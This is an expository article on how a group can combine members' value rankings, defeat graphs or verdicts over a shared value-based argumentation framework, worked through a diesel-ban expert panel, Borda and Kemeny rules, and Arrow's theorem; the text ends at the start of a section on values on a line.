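# Combining the judgments of several audiences over a shared argumentation framework

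## What do the members of the group share, and what do they disagree about?

Abstract argumentation is a field of logic and artificial intelligence that studies which arguments a reasonable person can accept together when some of them conflict. It represents arguments as a network in which some attack others. Value-based argumentation also links arguments to values, such as health or economic growth, which people rank differently. An attack that succeeds for one person may therefore fail for another.

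Members of a group may agree on what the arguments are and still disagree on the conclusion. This causes no trouble when each person decides alone, but a city council or an expert panel has to reach a single position. Its members could merge their rankings of the values, their views on which attacks count, or their verdicts on the arguments, and these methods can give different results. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn individual preferences into collective ones, supplies most of the tools, along with some theorems about what no rule can do.

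### Arguments and attacks

The standard model comes from *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995). An *argumentation framework* is a set of arguments and a relation specifying which arguments attack which. The model leaves out the internal structure of arguments, so one can draw a framework with dots for arguments and arrows for attacks.

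In a debate about banning diesel cars from a city, argument A is the proposal to ban them. Argument D objects that electric cars, the obvious replacement, need too many new charging stations. Argument E replies that the city can build some. E attacks D, and D attacks A. Most people would accept E, reject D and therefore accept A again. Dung's definitions give the same result, and they also cover networks of arguments too complicated to judge by intuition.

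A set of arguments is *conflict-free* if no member attacks itself or another member. In the chain, {A, E} and {D} are both conflict-free. This condition is weak, since someone who accepts only D has no reply to E. Dung therefore also requires defence. A set defends an argument if each of the argument's attackers is attacked by a member of the set. A conflict-free set that defends all its members is *admissible*. The admissible sets in the chain are the empty set, {E} and {A, E}. {A} is not admissible, because D attacks A and nothing in {A} attacks D.

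An admissible set can still leave out arguments that it defends. {E} defends A, for instance, without containing it. An admissible set that contains everything it defends is *complete*, and the word *extension* covers complete sets and the more specific kinds that Dung defines:

- The *grounded* extension is the smallest complete set. In a finite framework one builds it by taking the arguments without attackers, adding whatever they defend, and repeating until nothing new comes in. Every framework has exactly one, though it may be empty.
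- A *preferred* extension is an admissible set that is as large as possible, in the sense that no bigger admissible set contains it. Every framework has at least one and may have several.
- A *stable* extension is a conflict-free set that attacks every argument outside it. Some frameworks have none.

All of these coincide in the chain. The grounded construction starts with E, adds A at the next step and stops. The result, {A, E}, is also the only preferred extension and the only stable one.

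Dung's grounded, preferred and stable semantics can give different results when arguments attack each other in a cycle. In the Nixon diamond, a well-known example that Dung uses, one argument is that Nixon is a pacifist because he is a Quaker, and the other is that he is not a pacifist because he is a Republican. Each attacks the other, so there are two preferred extensions, one for each argument, and the grounded extension is empty. A cautious reasoner who follows the grounded extension accepts neither argument, while a bolder one who follows a preferred extension has to pick a side without a reason. If three arguments form a ring, each attacking the next, only the empty set is admissible, so even the bolder reasoner accepts nothing, and no stable extension exists.

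Many later papers use *labellings* instead of sets. A labelling marks every argument as in (accepted), out (rejected) or undecided. In a complete labelling, an argument is in exactly when all its attackers are out, and out exactly when at least one attacker is in; everything else is undecided. The chain has one complete labelling, with E in, D out and A in. The Nixon diamond has three, one of which leaves both arguments undecided. The undecided label is useful for groups because it distinguishes having no view on an argument from rejecting it, which a list of accepted arguments does not.

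### Values and audiences

In Dung's model every attack counts, which suits disputes about facts better than disputes about what to do. In *Persuasion in Practical Argument Using Value-based Argumentation Frameworks* (2003), Bench-Capon argued that in practical disputes often neither side can be proved wrong, and that an argument's strength depends on the social values it advances. He took the idea from Chaïm Perelman, a philosopher of law and rhetoric. An earlier paper, Bench-Capon's *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, illustrates it with income tax. One person wants to raise the tax to promote equality, and another opposes the increase because enterprise deserves its reward. The arguments conflict, but neither person has to withdraw. The egalitarian can accept that enterprise deserves reward, but not at the expense of equality.

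A *value-based argumentation framework* adds a set of values to the arguments and attacks, plus a function *val* that assigns to each argument the one value it promotes. An *audience* is a ranking of the values. The word suggests a crowd, but in this literature an audience is a single point of view, and each member of a group has one. Rankings here are strict and complete unless the text says otherwise, so that of any two values one ranks higher. The central definition is then:

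*a* defeats *b* for an audience if *a* attacks *b* and the audience does not rank *val*(*b*) above *val*(*a*).

An attack fails only when the audience ranks the target's value above the attacker's, so attacks between arguments with the same value always succeed. A ranking can cancel attacks but cannot create new ones. Deleting the failed attacks leaves the audience's *defeat graph*, which is an ordinary argumentation framework, so all of Dung's definitions apply to it unchanged.

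When audiences rank values strictly, no audience's defeat graph has a cycle unless the original framework has a cycle of attacks among arguments that all promote the same value. Lisowski (2018), in *Preventing Manipulation in Aggregating Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, credits this simplification to Bench-Capon. An attack counts as a defeat only if the target's value does not rank above the attacker's, so the value stays the same or drops with each defeat. If the defeats form a cycle, they lead back to the starting argument, so the value cannot drop at any step. Because the ranking is strict, all the arguments on the cycle must then promote the same value.

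Dung had already shown that a finite framework without cycles has exactly one complete extension, which is also grounded, preferred and stable. A stable extension attacks every argument it leaves out, so no argument remains undecided and the audience reaches one definite verdict. This extension is easy to compute by accepting every argument that nothing defeats, removing the arguments those defeat, and repeating with the rest. In frameworks with cycles, deciding whether an argument belongs to some preferred extension is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every large framework.

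Attack cycles among arguments that promote the same value remain a problem, and Bench-Capon is uneasy about allowing them. A cycle with an odd number of arguments is a kind of paradox, in which an audience cannot consistently accept any of them. If the number is even, the cycle is a dilemma that ranking the values doesn't resolve. Ties between values cause similar trouble. If two arguments attack each other and an audience is indifferent between their values, both attacks succeed and, as in the Nixon diamond, the ranking can't settle which argument to accept.

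### Three experts on a diesel ban

Lisowski, Doutre and Grandi (2019), in *Aggregation in Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, use the example of a panel of three experts who must advise on a diesel ban. They adapted it from *Rationalisation of Profiles of Abstract Argumentation Frameworks* by Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues (2016). The values are environmental responsibility, social fairness, infrastructure efficiency and economic viability, shortened below to environment, fairness, infrastructure and economy.

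| | Argument | Value |
|---|---|---|
| A | The city should ban diesel cars. | environment |
| B | Artisans deserve protection and cannot afford to replace their cars. | fairness |
| C | The city can subsidise electric cars for artisans. | fairness |
| D | Electric cars would need too many new charging stations. | infrastructure |
| E | The city can build charging stations. | infrastructure |
| F | The city cannot afford any extra costs. | economy |
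| G | Health matters more than the economy, so the city should spend what it takes. | environment |

Lisowski's thesis lists eight attacks. B and D attack A. C and E are both offers to pay for a remedy, and C attacks B while E attacks D. F attacks C and E, and F and G attack each other.

Without the values, this framework does not determine which arguments to accept. Airiau and colleagues observe that {A, C, E, G} and {B, D, F} are both admissible. The city can ban diesel cars and pay for the consequences, or refuse to spend and keep allowing them. The grounded extension is empty because every argument has an attacker.

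Each expert's ranking breaks the deadlock differently. The table lists each expert's ranking from highest to lowest, the attacks that fail for that expert, and the arguments the expert accepts under the definitions above, as applied to their defeat graph.

| | Ranking | Failed attacks | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | economy, infrastructure, fairness, environment | G on F | B, D, F |
| Expert 2 | economy, environment, fairness, infrastructure | G on F, B on A, D on A | A, B, D, F |
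| Expert 3 | fairness, environment, economy, infrastructure | D on A, F on C, F on G | A, C, E, G |

For Expert 1, nothing defeats F, the argument that there is no money, and F defeats C, E and G. Because both remedies are defeated, the complaints about artisans and charging stations are undefeated. Both complaints defeat A, so she rejects the ban.

Expert 2 also ranks the economy first and begins the same way, accepting B, D and F and rejecting C, E and G. But she ranks the environment above fairness and infrastructure, so neither B nor D defeats A, and she accepts the ban.

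Expert 3 also accepts it, but for different reasons. Nothing defeats G or C for her. G defeats F, which reinstates E, and C and E defeat the two objections to the ban.

Expert 2 accepts A together with B and D, even though B and D attack A. Bench-Capon and Atkinson (2009), in *Abstract Argumentation and Values*, defend allowing this with the example of two people travelling to Paris. One wants to fly because it is quicker, and the other wants to take the train because it is more pleasant. The one who chooses the train does not have to deny that the plane is quicker. Similarly, Expert 2 would ban diesel cars even though artisans will suffer and the charging stations are missing, and she would not spend money on either problem.

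The two experts who favour the ban support quite different policies. Experts 2 and 3 agree on A but on none of the other six arguments. Experts 1 and 2 disagree only on A.

One can also ask how much the ban depends on the exact ranking. Four values allow 24 strict rankings. The twelve that put the environment above the economy all lead to Expert 3's set, whatever they do with the other two values, because G then eliminates F. Among the remaining twelve, A falls only if fairness or infrastructure ranks somewhere between the economy and the environment. Take fairness: it has to rank low enough for F to defeat C, which leaves B standing, and high enough for B to defeat A. Six rankings have something in between, Expert 1's among them, so 18 of the 24 accept the ban. (This counts rankings, not people. Real councillors may well cluster in the other six.)

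Bench-Capon calls an argument *objectively acceptable* if every possible audience accepts it and *subjectively acceptable* if at least one does. Each of the seven arguments is accepted by at least one of the three experts but not by all of them, so all seven are subjectively acceptable and none is objectively acceptable.

### The common ground

The experts share everything in the first table, along with the list of attacks. They agree on the arguments and on the value that each argument promotes, and only their rankings differ. Lisowski and colleagues call this assumption a common ground. They admit that it is restrictive and that people in real disputes often disagree on these points as well.

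The value labels deserve more scrutiny than they usually get, because they can change the verdicts. Bench-Capon and Atkinson give purely factual arguments a special value, Truth, and require every audience to rank it first. Otherwise a traveller could dismiss the fact of a rail strike because she preferred to go by train. The example treats F, the claim that the city cannot afford extra costs, as an appeal to economic viability, but a city treasurer might call it a plain fact about the budget. If the panel labelled F with Truth, F would defeat C, E and G for everybody, and nothing would defeat F. Expert 3 would then lose the subsidy for artisans, so B would stand, and since she ranks fairness above the environment, B would defeat A. She would switch sides, and the panel's two-to-one majority for the ban would become a two-to-one majority against it, without any change in how its members rank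 the original four values.

One can partly check whether differences in ranking explain a disagreement. In a shorter paper with the same title as their 2016 one, Airiau, Bonzon and colleagues describe two members who look at the same three arguments. One member reports that the first argument attacks the second, the second attacks the third, and the third attacks the first. The other reports no attacks. To cancel all three attacks, the second member would have to rank the second argument's value above the first's, the third's above the second's, and the first's above the third's, which no ranking can do. The two must therefore disagree about something else, perhaps about which values the arguments promote or what the arguments mean. Passing the check does not prove that members agree about which values the arguments promote. Groups whose members see different arguments or attacks in the first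 place need other methods.

### From individual views to a collective one

A *profile* lists what the members submit, with one entry per member. The entries may be rankings, defeat graphs or labellings. An *aggregation rule* is a function that turns every possible profile into one collective ranking, graph or labelling. A defeat graph carries less information than the ranking behind it. For example, Expert 1 could swap infrastructure and fairness in her ranking without changing her graph, because no argument about one of these values attacks an argument about the other.

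Social choice theorists judge rules by general conditions, often called axioms, which must hold for every profile and not just for a convenient one. Lisowski and colleagues state them for rankings and for graphs:

- *Unanimity*: whatever all members agree on is part of the collective result. All three experts rank the economy above infrastructure, so a unanimous rule must do so too. If they submit graphs, it must keep the attacks of C on B, E on D and F on E.
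- *Anonymity*: it makes no difference who submitted what. If Experts 1 and 3 trade rankings, the result stays put.
- *Independence*: the collective decision on one item depends only on what the members say about that item. Whether the group ranks fairness above the environment may depend on the fact that Experts 1 and 3 do so and Expert 2 does not, but not on where anybody places the economy.
- *Dictatorship* is the thing to avoid. A rule is dictatorial if there is one fixed member whose input it always returns, whatever the others submit. A member who happens to get her way on one occasion is no dictator in this sense.

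Independence is the most demanding of these and the least obviously desirable. It keeps the group's ranking of two values from changing just because a member moved a third, but it also prevents the rule from taking into account how far apart a member ranks them.

*Collective rationality*, a further condition about coherence, requires the collective result to meet a stated standard whenever every member's input does. For graphs, an obvious standard is that some strict ranking of the values could have produced the graph.

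*Quota rules*, which keep an attack if at least a fixed number or share of the members support it, can fail that standard. With a quota of one, the panel keeps all eight attacks, because each succeeds for at least one expert. This restores the deadlock between F and G, and no strict ranking leaves both of those attacks in place. With a quota of three, only the three unanimous attacks survive and neither F nor G defeats the other, which no strict ranking can produce either. The majority rule, with a quota of two, avoids both problems on this panel, but the ban is rejected in the resulting graph even though two of the three experts accept it.

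## Does it matter at which stage the views are combined?

The majority graph can reject a ban that most of the experts accept because each expert reaches her view in steps, from a ranking to a defeat graph to a verdict. A group can combine its views after any of these steps:

- It can merge the rankings into one, then derive a defeat graph and a set of accepted arguments from it.
- It can let each member derive her own defeat graph, merge the graphs, and work out which arguments to accept in the result.
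- It can let each member reach her own verdict on every argument and merge only the verdicts.

*Collective argumentation*, a survey by Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday (2017), calls the last method argument-wise. It calls the other two framework-wise because they settle how the arguments interact before determining which ones to accept.

### The panel's answer at each stage

Lisowski and colleagues derive the collective defeat graphs for the diesel example but do not say which arguments the panel would then accept. The verdicts below are therefore calculated from their rankings and Dung's definitions.

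The rankings are merged with the Borda rule, which gives a value one point for every value ranked below it. With four values, an expert's first choice gets three points and her last gets none.

| | Economy | Fairness | Environment | Infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Expert 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Expert 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The panel's ranking is therefore economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure, which none of its members holds. Two attacks fail under this ranking. G (health matters more than the economy) does not defeat F (there is no money), because the environment ranks below the economy. D (too few charging stations) does not defeat A, the ban, because infrastructure ranks below the environment.

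The rest of the reasoning is much the same as for Expert 1. Nothing defeats F, which defeats G and both remedies, so B and D stand. Fairness ranks above the environment, so B, the argument about artisans, defeats A. The panel accepts B, D and F and rejects the ban.

If the panel merges the defeat graphs instead, it can take a majority vote on each attack.

| Attack | Succeeds for | Majority keeps it? |
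|---|---|---|
| C on B, E on D, F on E | Experts 1, 2 and 3 | yes |
| F on C, F on G | Experts 1 and 2 | yes |
| B on A | Experts 1 and 3 | yes |
| D on A | Expert 1 | no |
| G on F | Expert 3 | no |

The same six attacks remain as under the Borda ranking, so the panel again accepts B, D and F and rejects the ban.

The result changes if the panel votes on the arguments. Experts 2 and 3 accept A, so it passes by two votes to one. B, D and F pass with the votes of Experts 1 and 2. C, E and G fail, since only Expert 3 accepts them. The panel therefore accepts {A, B, D, F}, which is the same as Expert 2's verdict because Experts 1 and 3 disagree about all seven arguments, leaving Expert 2 with the casting vote on each.

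The panel now accepts both the ban (A) and B, which attacks it. That is coherent for Expert 2, but her two colleagues rank fairness above the environment, so B defeats A by majority. A chair who knew the three rankings in advance could choose the voting procedure to decide whether the ban is accepted.

The first two methods can also give different results. In a variation by Lisowski and colleagues, Expert 2 swaps her two lowest values, so that infrastructure ranks above fairness. As with Expert 1, the swap leaves her defeat graph unchanged, so her verdict and the majority on every attack stay the same. In the Borda count, however, fairness loses a point and ties with the environment at four. Lisowski and colleagues assume a tie-breaking order that favours the environment, so B no longer defeats A. The ban would therefore pass if the panel merged the rankings but fail if it merged the graphs.

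### The discursive dilemma

Courts with several judges face a similar problem. Suppose three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. They agree that, under the law, she is liable if and only if there was a valid contract and she did what it forbade, but they disagree about the facts.

| | Was there a valid contract? | Did she do what it forbade? | Is she liable? |
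|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent, but the majority's answers contradict each other. A majority finds that the contract was valid, and a majority finds that the defendant did what it forbade. Together these findings make her liable, yet two of the three judges say she isn't. This is the *discursive dilemma*, also called the doctrinal paradox. A court can avoid the contradiction with a *premise-based procedure*, in which the judges vote on the two factual questions and derive the conclusion from the results, so the defendant loses. Under a *conclusion-based procedure*, they vote only on liability and she wins, but the court has no agreed reason to give her.

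The same kind of table works for the diesel panel. The majority finds that D does not defeat the ban, so only objection B can decide the matter for the group.

| | Does she accept B? | Does B defeat the ban? | Does she accept the ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 2 | yes | no | yes |
| Expert 3 | no | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Anyone who answers yes to the first two questions must reject the ban. Each expert follows this rule, but the majority answers violate it. Expert 2 accepts the ban because she considers B too weak to defeat it, and Expert 3 accepts it because the subsidy counters B, but neither reason has majority support.

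Merging the rankings or the defeat graphs is premise-based, since the group settles its reasons first and calculates the verdict. A vote on A alone would be conclusion-based, and the ban would pass. Voting on all seven arguments goes further than that, because the panel also takes a position on B, and this is how it can end up accepting two arguments that conflict by its own majority's lights. (Theorems about voting on labellings, which come later, show how hard it is to rule such conflicts out.)

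Attacks are both conclusions and premises. An expert infers from her ranking whether B defeats A, then uses the answer to reach her verdict on the ban. Lisowski and colleagues therefore find a similar dilemma one step earlier, in the choice between merging values and merging attacks.

*Collective argumentation* summarises the work of Gabriella Pigozzi, who considers both standard procedures unsatisfactory. In her alternative, the group chooses among packages, each containing a conclusion and its premises, so the conclusion stays consistent with the premises. A simple majority vote could not settle that choice on the diesel panel, because each of the three experts holds a different package.

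### Reasons or verdicts?

The main argument for combining reasons is that the group can explain the result. Suppose the panel votes on the arguments and recommends the ban, and the artisans ask why their hardship did not count. The panel has accepted that they cannot afford new cars and has turned down the subsidy. To defend the ban, it would have to say that the environment matters more than fairness, since {A, B, D, F} follows only from rankings that put the environment first of the two. But two of the three experts rank fairness higher. If the panel had merged the rankings, it could at least tell whoever was disappointed which value outweighed theirs.

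A panel that has combined its experts' reasons can also reuse them when a new argument is added. Suppose the national government offers to cover the extra costs. This new argument attacks F, and if it promotes economic viability, as F does, the attack succeeds under every ranking. A panel with a merged ranking or a merged graph can recalculate immediately. It rejects F, accepts the subsidy and the charging stations again, rejects both objections, and accepts the ban. A panel that has only its vote counts must ask the experts again. A merged ranking is more useful than a merged graph because it also settles attacks between values that were not opposed in the earlier debate, such as fairness and infrastructure.

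According to *Collective argumentation*, Coste-Marquis and colleagues, who pioneered the merging of argumentation frameworks, call the argument-wise approach naive for a related reason. Once each member has reduced her view to a list of accepted arguments, the attacks she based it on are lost. They think voting on such lists could make sense only if all members start with the same arguments. The members of the diesel panel do, but voting on their lists still loses the information about who thinks B defeats A.

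On the other side, combining reasons can overrule the members' conclusions, even unanimous ones. Imagine three councillors considering a new stadium, which would promote sport. There are three objections: noise (health), cost (the economy) and the loss of a park (the environment). Nothing attacks the objections, and the councillors rank the values as follows:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
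|---|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | health | sport | economy | environment |
| Councillor 2 | economy | sport | environment | health |
| Councillor 3 | environment | sport | health | economy |

All three councillors reject the stadium, each because of the one objection whose value she ranks above sport. But each objection defeats the stadium for only one councillor, so a majority vote on the attacks removes all three attacks, and the council builds a stadium that none of its members wants. Applying the Borda rule to their rankings of values gives the same result, since sport gets six points and every other value gets four, so no objection succeeds. Majority voting respects unanimity about attacks, and the Borda rule respects unanimity about pairs of values, but neither guarantees that a unanimous verdict is preserved.

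Delobelle and colleagues, also discussed in *Collective argumentation*, defend combining verdicts when several groups of experts debate a common topic and each delivers a set of arguments to accept. They hold that the structure of each group's internal debate is not central to combining the verdicts. This is plausible when the debates are over and someone only has to use the results, but less plausible for a panel that must answer to the people its decision affects.

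Bodanza, Tohmé and Auday found hardly any further discussion of which approach is fairer or more rational, and left that question to philosophers. The choice seems to depend largely on what the group has to produce. A court or a regulator has to give reasons and will face similar cases next year, which favours combining the reasons. For a single yes-or-no decision that nobody has to justify, it is hard to see why a council should build the stadium. A computer can calculate both results from the same rankings, so a group could also compare them before deciding and treat a difference as a sign that people are agreeing for incompatible reasons.

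### When do the methods agree?

Bodanza and Auday (2009), in *Social Argument Justification*, asked under what conditions merging the attacks and merging the verdicts lead to the same accepted arguments. They considered quota rules and rules based on decisive sets, which are sets of members who can settle an issue by agreeing on it. *Collective argumentation* describes the restrictions they found as rather severe. Among them are:

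- There are at most three arguments.
- The number of members is odd, and they decide by absolute majority.
- For each member, no argument attacks itself and no two arguments attack each other.
- Members agree on which pairs of arguments conflict, though they may disagree on which argument in a pair attacks the other.
- They all agree on at least one attack.

The diesel panel has too many arguments, and it also violates the condition about conflicting pairs, because Expert 2 sees no successful attack between A and B while the others do. Value-based frameworks will often violate this condition, because one member's ranking can keep a one-way attack while another's removes it and leaves no conflict between the two arguments. If two arguments with different values attack each other, as F and G do, the members can disagree only about the direction of the successful attack.

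The methods can give different results with only three arguments. In an example from *Collective argumentation*, two members accept *a* and *c*, and the third accepts only *b*. For the first member, *a* defeats *b* and *b* defeats *c*. For the second, *c* defeats *b* and *b* defeats *a*. For the third, *b* defeats both of the others. A majority vote on the verdicts accepts *a* and *c*. A majority vote on the attacks keeps only *b*'s attacks on *a* and *c*, so nothing defeats *b* and the group accepts *b* alone. This group meets every condition on the list except the last.

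An example shows what the last condition adds. Three arguments each conflict with the other two, and no member's graph has a cycle, so each member accepts only the argument that defeats the other two. If everybody agrees that *a* defeats *b*, nobody accepts *b*. The choice is then between *a* and *c*, and a majority vote on the attack between them gives the same winner as a majority vote on the verdicts. Without a unanimous attack, it can happen that the verdicts split three ways and no argument has a majority, while majority voting on the attacks still produces a winner.

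Later results by Auday, which *Collective argumentation* also reports, are mostly negative. If the group adopts only what all its members agree on, the methods can give different results even with two members, two arguments and no cycles. Suppose *a* defeats *b* for one member and *b* defeats *a* for the other. The members have no defeat in common, so the merged graph has none and the group accepts both arguments. But each member accepts a different argument, so a unanimous vote on the verdicts accepts neither. Auday extends the negative result to other quotas and to rules that require only a selected set of members to agree.

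He also found a positive result for "revealed" attacks, which need only produce the same verdict as a member's original attacks. If the original graphs have no cycles and the group keeps every revealed attack, its grounded extension contains exactly the arguments that all members accept. This holds, for example, when each member's revealed attacks run from every argument she accepts to every argument she rejects. Arguments that everyone accepts then have no attackers, and they defeat whatever any member rejects. But these attacks already contain the verdicts, so merging them is hardly an independent way to reach the same answer. The method is also very cautious. It accepts nothing on the diesel panel, where no argument has the support of all three experts.

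## What happens when the value rankings are merged first?

A group that merges its rankings first treats the merged ranking as that of one more audience, and derives a defeat graph and then a verdict from it. Both derivations are mechanical, so the outcome depends on the rule used to merge the rankings. *Social Welfare Semantics for Value-Based Argumentation Framework* (Pu, Luo and colleagues, 2013) proposed merging preferences over values before Lisowski and colleagues examined what the procedure can guarantee.

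### Majority, Borda and Kemeny

*Pairwise majority* compares the values two at a time and ranks one above the other if most members do. With strict rankings and an odd number of members, no pair can tie. The table shows the diesel panel's votes, first with the original rankings and then in the variation where Expert 2 swaps her two lowest values, fairness and infrastructure.

| | Original rankings | After Expert 2's swap |
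|---|---|---|
| Economy above infrastructure | 3–0 | 3–0 |
| Economy above fairness | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Economy above environment | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Fairness above environment | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Environment above infrastructure | 2–1 | 2–1 |
| Fairness above infrastructure | 2–1 | 1–2 |

The original votes produce the same ranking as the Borda count did: economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure. After the swap they produce no ranking, because one majority puts fairness above the environment, another puts the environment above infrastructure, and a third puts infrastructure above fairness. This is Condorcet's paradox, in which the majority preferences form a cycle even though each expert's own ranking is coherent.

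The panel could ignore how fairness compares with infrastructure, because none of its eight attacks happens to depend on that comparison. But a group that needed all three comparisons would have no coherent ranking to apply.

The *Borda rule* avoids cycles because it orders the values by their total points, but it needs a way to break ties.

The *Kemeny rule* picks the ranking with the smallest total distance from the members' rankings. The distance between two rankings, known as the Kendall tau distance, is the number of pairs that they order differently. *Finding Our Moral Values* (Abia Alonso, Serramia and Alonso, 2025) mentions the rule as a classic case of choosing a consensus by distance. On the diesel panel, the ranking (economy, fairness, environment, infrastructure) differs from Expert 1's on two pairs, from Expert 2's on one and from Expert 3's on two. Its total distance is five,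 and every other ranking has a higher total.

Kemeny always agrees with pairwise majority when the majorities form a ranking, since following the majority on a pair minimizes disagreement about that pair. When the majorities form a cycle, any ranking must contradict at least one of them, and Kemeny selects a ranking with the least total disagreement. After Expert 2's swap, three rankings tie with a total disagreement of six. Two of them lead the panel to reject the diesel ban and the other leads it to accept, so the outcome depends on the tie-breaking order.

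### Arrow's theorem

With three or more values, every rule has some weakness of this kind. Kenneth Arrow proved this in *Social Choice and Individual Values* (1951), and Lisowski and colleagues use the version for strict rankings. In that version, if a unanimous and independent rule accepts every possible profile of strict rankings of at least three values and always returns a strict ranking, it is a dictatorship.

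One way to prove it is to look for smaller and smaller sets of members who can impose their view. A set is *decisive* if, for any two values, the group ranks the first above the second whenever everyone in the set does.

A set of people that can decide one pair of values against everybody else can decide every pair. Suppose the group ranks *v* above *w* whenever everybody in a set S does and everybody else disagrees. Take a profile in which the members of S rank *v* above *w* and *w* above a third value *x*, while everybody else ranks *w* above both *v* and *x*. The group ranks *v* above *w* by assumption and *w* above *x* because everybody does, so it must rank *v* above *x*. The profile leaves open how the people outside S compare *v* with *x*, so by independence their opinions on that pair make no difference. Similar steps extend the power of S to every other pair, which makes S decisive.

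By unanimity, the whole group is decisive. Now split any decisive set of two or more members into two parts, S and T, and consider this profile:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of S | *v* | *w* | *x* |
| Members of T | *w* | *x* | *v* |
| Everybody else | *x* | *v* | *w* |

Everybody in S and T ranks *w* above *x*, so the group must too. If the group also ranks *w* above *v*, it agrees with T against everyone else, so T is decisive. If the group ranks *v* above *w*, it must also rank *v* above *x*, which only the members of S do, so S is decisive. Either way, a smaller set is decisive, and repeating the split eventually leaves one member, the dictator.

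Each rule escapes the theorem by giving something up. Pairwise majority is unanimous and independent and has no dictator, but it doesn't always return a ranking. Borda and Kemeny do always return one once they have a way to break ties, and they respect unanimity, but they violate independence. (A group could also adopt the same fixed ranking whatever its members say. That rule is independent and has no dictator, but it ignores even unanimous opinions.)

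With only two values and an odd number of members, a majority vote satisfies every condition, because majority preferences can form a cycle only when there are at least three values.

### What a merged ranking guarantees

The main advantage of Borda or Kemeny is that the collective defeat graph always follows from a value ranking. Lisowski and colleagues call such a graph justifiable. Someone with a coherent view of the values could hold it, even if nobody in the group does. Majority votes on separate attacks do not guarantee a justifiable graph.

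Like a single audience, the group gets exactly one extension unless arguments that promote the same value attack each other in a cycle. With only one extension, it doesn't need another rule to choose between rival sets of arguments.

Merging the value rankings first requires members to provide more information. A member may be willing to say which attacks she finds convincing but not to rank fairness against economic viability in public. The group also has to know which value each argument promotes, which it doesn't need to know to count votes on attacks.

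### Identical defeat graphs, different results

Giving up independence also has a less obvious drawback. For example, suppose a debate has three arguments, *a*1, *a*2 and *a*3, which promote the values *v*1, *v*2 and *v*3 respectively. The arguments *a*1 and *a*2 attack each other, and *a*3 conflicts with neither. Three of the five members rank *v*1 first, then *v*2, then *v*3. The table gives the Borda scores under two possible rankings for the other two members.

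| Ranking of the other two members | *v*1 | *v*2 | *v*3 | The group accepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *v*2, *v*3, *v*1 | 6 | 7 | 2 | *a*2 and *a*3 |
| *v*2, *v*1, *v*3 | 8 | 7 | 0 | *a*1 and *a*3 |

Each member's defeat graph is the same in both cases. For three members *a*1 defeats *a*2, and for the other two *a*2 defeats *a*1. The cases differ only in whether two members rank *v*3 above or below *v*1. That ranking doesn't affect which arguments defeat which, but changing it reverses the group's verdict.

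A defender of Borda could reply that the change carries information, because members who put *v*1 last, behind even *v*3, seem to oppose it more strongly than members who put it second. But the gap between two values in a ranking depends on which other values are on the list. If nobody had raised *a*3, the group would have ranked only *v*1 and *v*2, and *v*1 would have won by three points to two. So in the first case, adding an argument that attacks nothing, and that nothing attacks, changes which of the other arguments the group accepts, and the people whose argument lost would have good reason to complain.

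Lisowski and colleagues call the missing property *interpretation independence*. A rule for merging rankings has this property if, in every value-based framework, any two profiles of rankings lead to the same collective defeat graph whenever each member's defeat graph is the same under both. They prove that a rule is interpretation independent exactly when it is independent in the ordinary sense.

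One direction follows from how attacks succeed. A member's defeat graph shows how she orders any two values whose arguments attack each other. An independent rule orders those two values using only this information from each member, and the order of any other pair doesn't affect the collective graph.

Conversely, suppose a rule is not independent. Then there are two profiles in which the same members rank *v*1 above *v*2, but the rule ranks *v*1 higher in only one of them. If each value has one argument, and only the arguments for *v*1 and *v*2 attack each other, the two profiles produce the same individual graphs but opposite collective ones, as in the Borda example.

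Together with Arrow's theorem, this gives the impossibility result of Lisowski and colleagues. They say that a rule for merging rankings *corresponds* to a rule for merging graphs if the members' defeat graphs alone always determine its collective graph. For three or more values, the only unanimous rule with this property is a dictatorship. Any other unanimous rule that always returns a ranking will sometimes use opinions that make no difference to any member's defeat graph.

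Kemeny is no exception, although it gives the same verdict in both cases of the five-member example. Keep the same three arguments and suppose there are seven members:

| Number of members | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | *v*1 | *v*2 | *v*3 |
| 3 | *v*2 | *v*3 | *v*1 |
| 2 | *v*3 | *v*1 | *v*2 |

Four members rank *v*1 above *v*2, but the majorities for *v*2 over *v*3 and for *v*3 over *v*1 are larger, at five to two. Kemeny's rule reverses the smallest majority and returns *v*2, *v*3, *v*1, so the group accepts *a*2. If all seven members move *v*3 to the bottom and change nothing else, the cycle disappears, Kemeny ranks *v*1 first, and the group accepts *a*1. Again, no defeat graph has changed. With Kemeny, at least, this problem arises only in profiles with majority cycles, while with Borda it can arise without one.

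### When the problem cannot arise

Lisowski and colleagues identify two kinds of framework in which every rule for merging rankings is safe. One kind has at most two values. If arguments for different values attack each other, each member's graph shows which value she ranks higher. Otherwise, the ranking has no effect, so everybody has the same graph.

A framework with more values is safe if, for every pair of values, some argument for one attacks an argument for the other. Each possible defeat graph then fits exactly one ranking, so different profiles of rankings always produce different profiles of graphs. If any pair lacks such an attack, a member who ranks the two values next to each other can swap them without changing her graph.

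The attacks in the diesel debate cover five of the six pairs of its four values, all but fairness and infrastructure. The graphs of Experts 1 and 2 therefore fit two rankings each. Expert 3's graph fits only one, since she ranks fairness above the environment and the environment above infrastructure. The same three graphs could therefore come from four different profiles. Under the Borda rule, the panel rejects the ban in three of them. In the fourth, the variation with Expert 2's swap, the result depends on the tie-breaking order.

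An extra argument could fill this gap by requiring Expert 2 to show in her graph which of the two values she ranks higher. For example, somebody might object that subsidised electric cars would overload the power grid, an argument about infrastructure that attacks the subsidy for artisans. But a debate with ten values has 45 pairs of values, and it would be surprising if people had raised a conflict for each.

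### Values on a line

Arrow's theorem assumes that members may submit any ranking. If a group's rankings follow a pattern, pairwise majority may avoid cycles.

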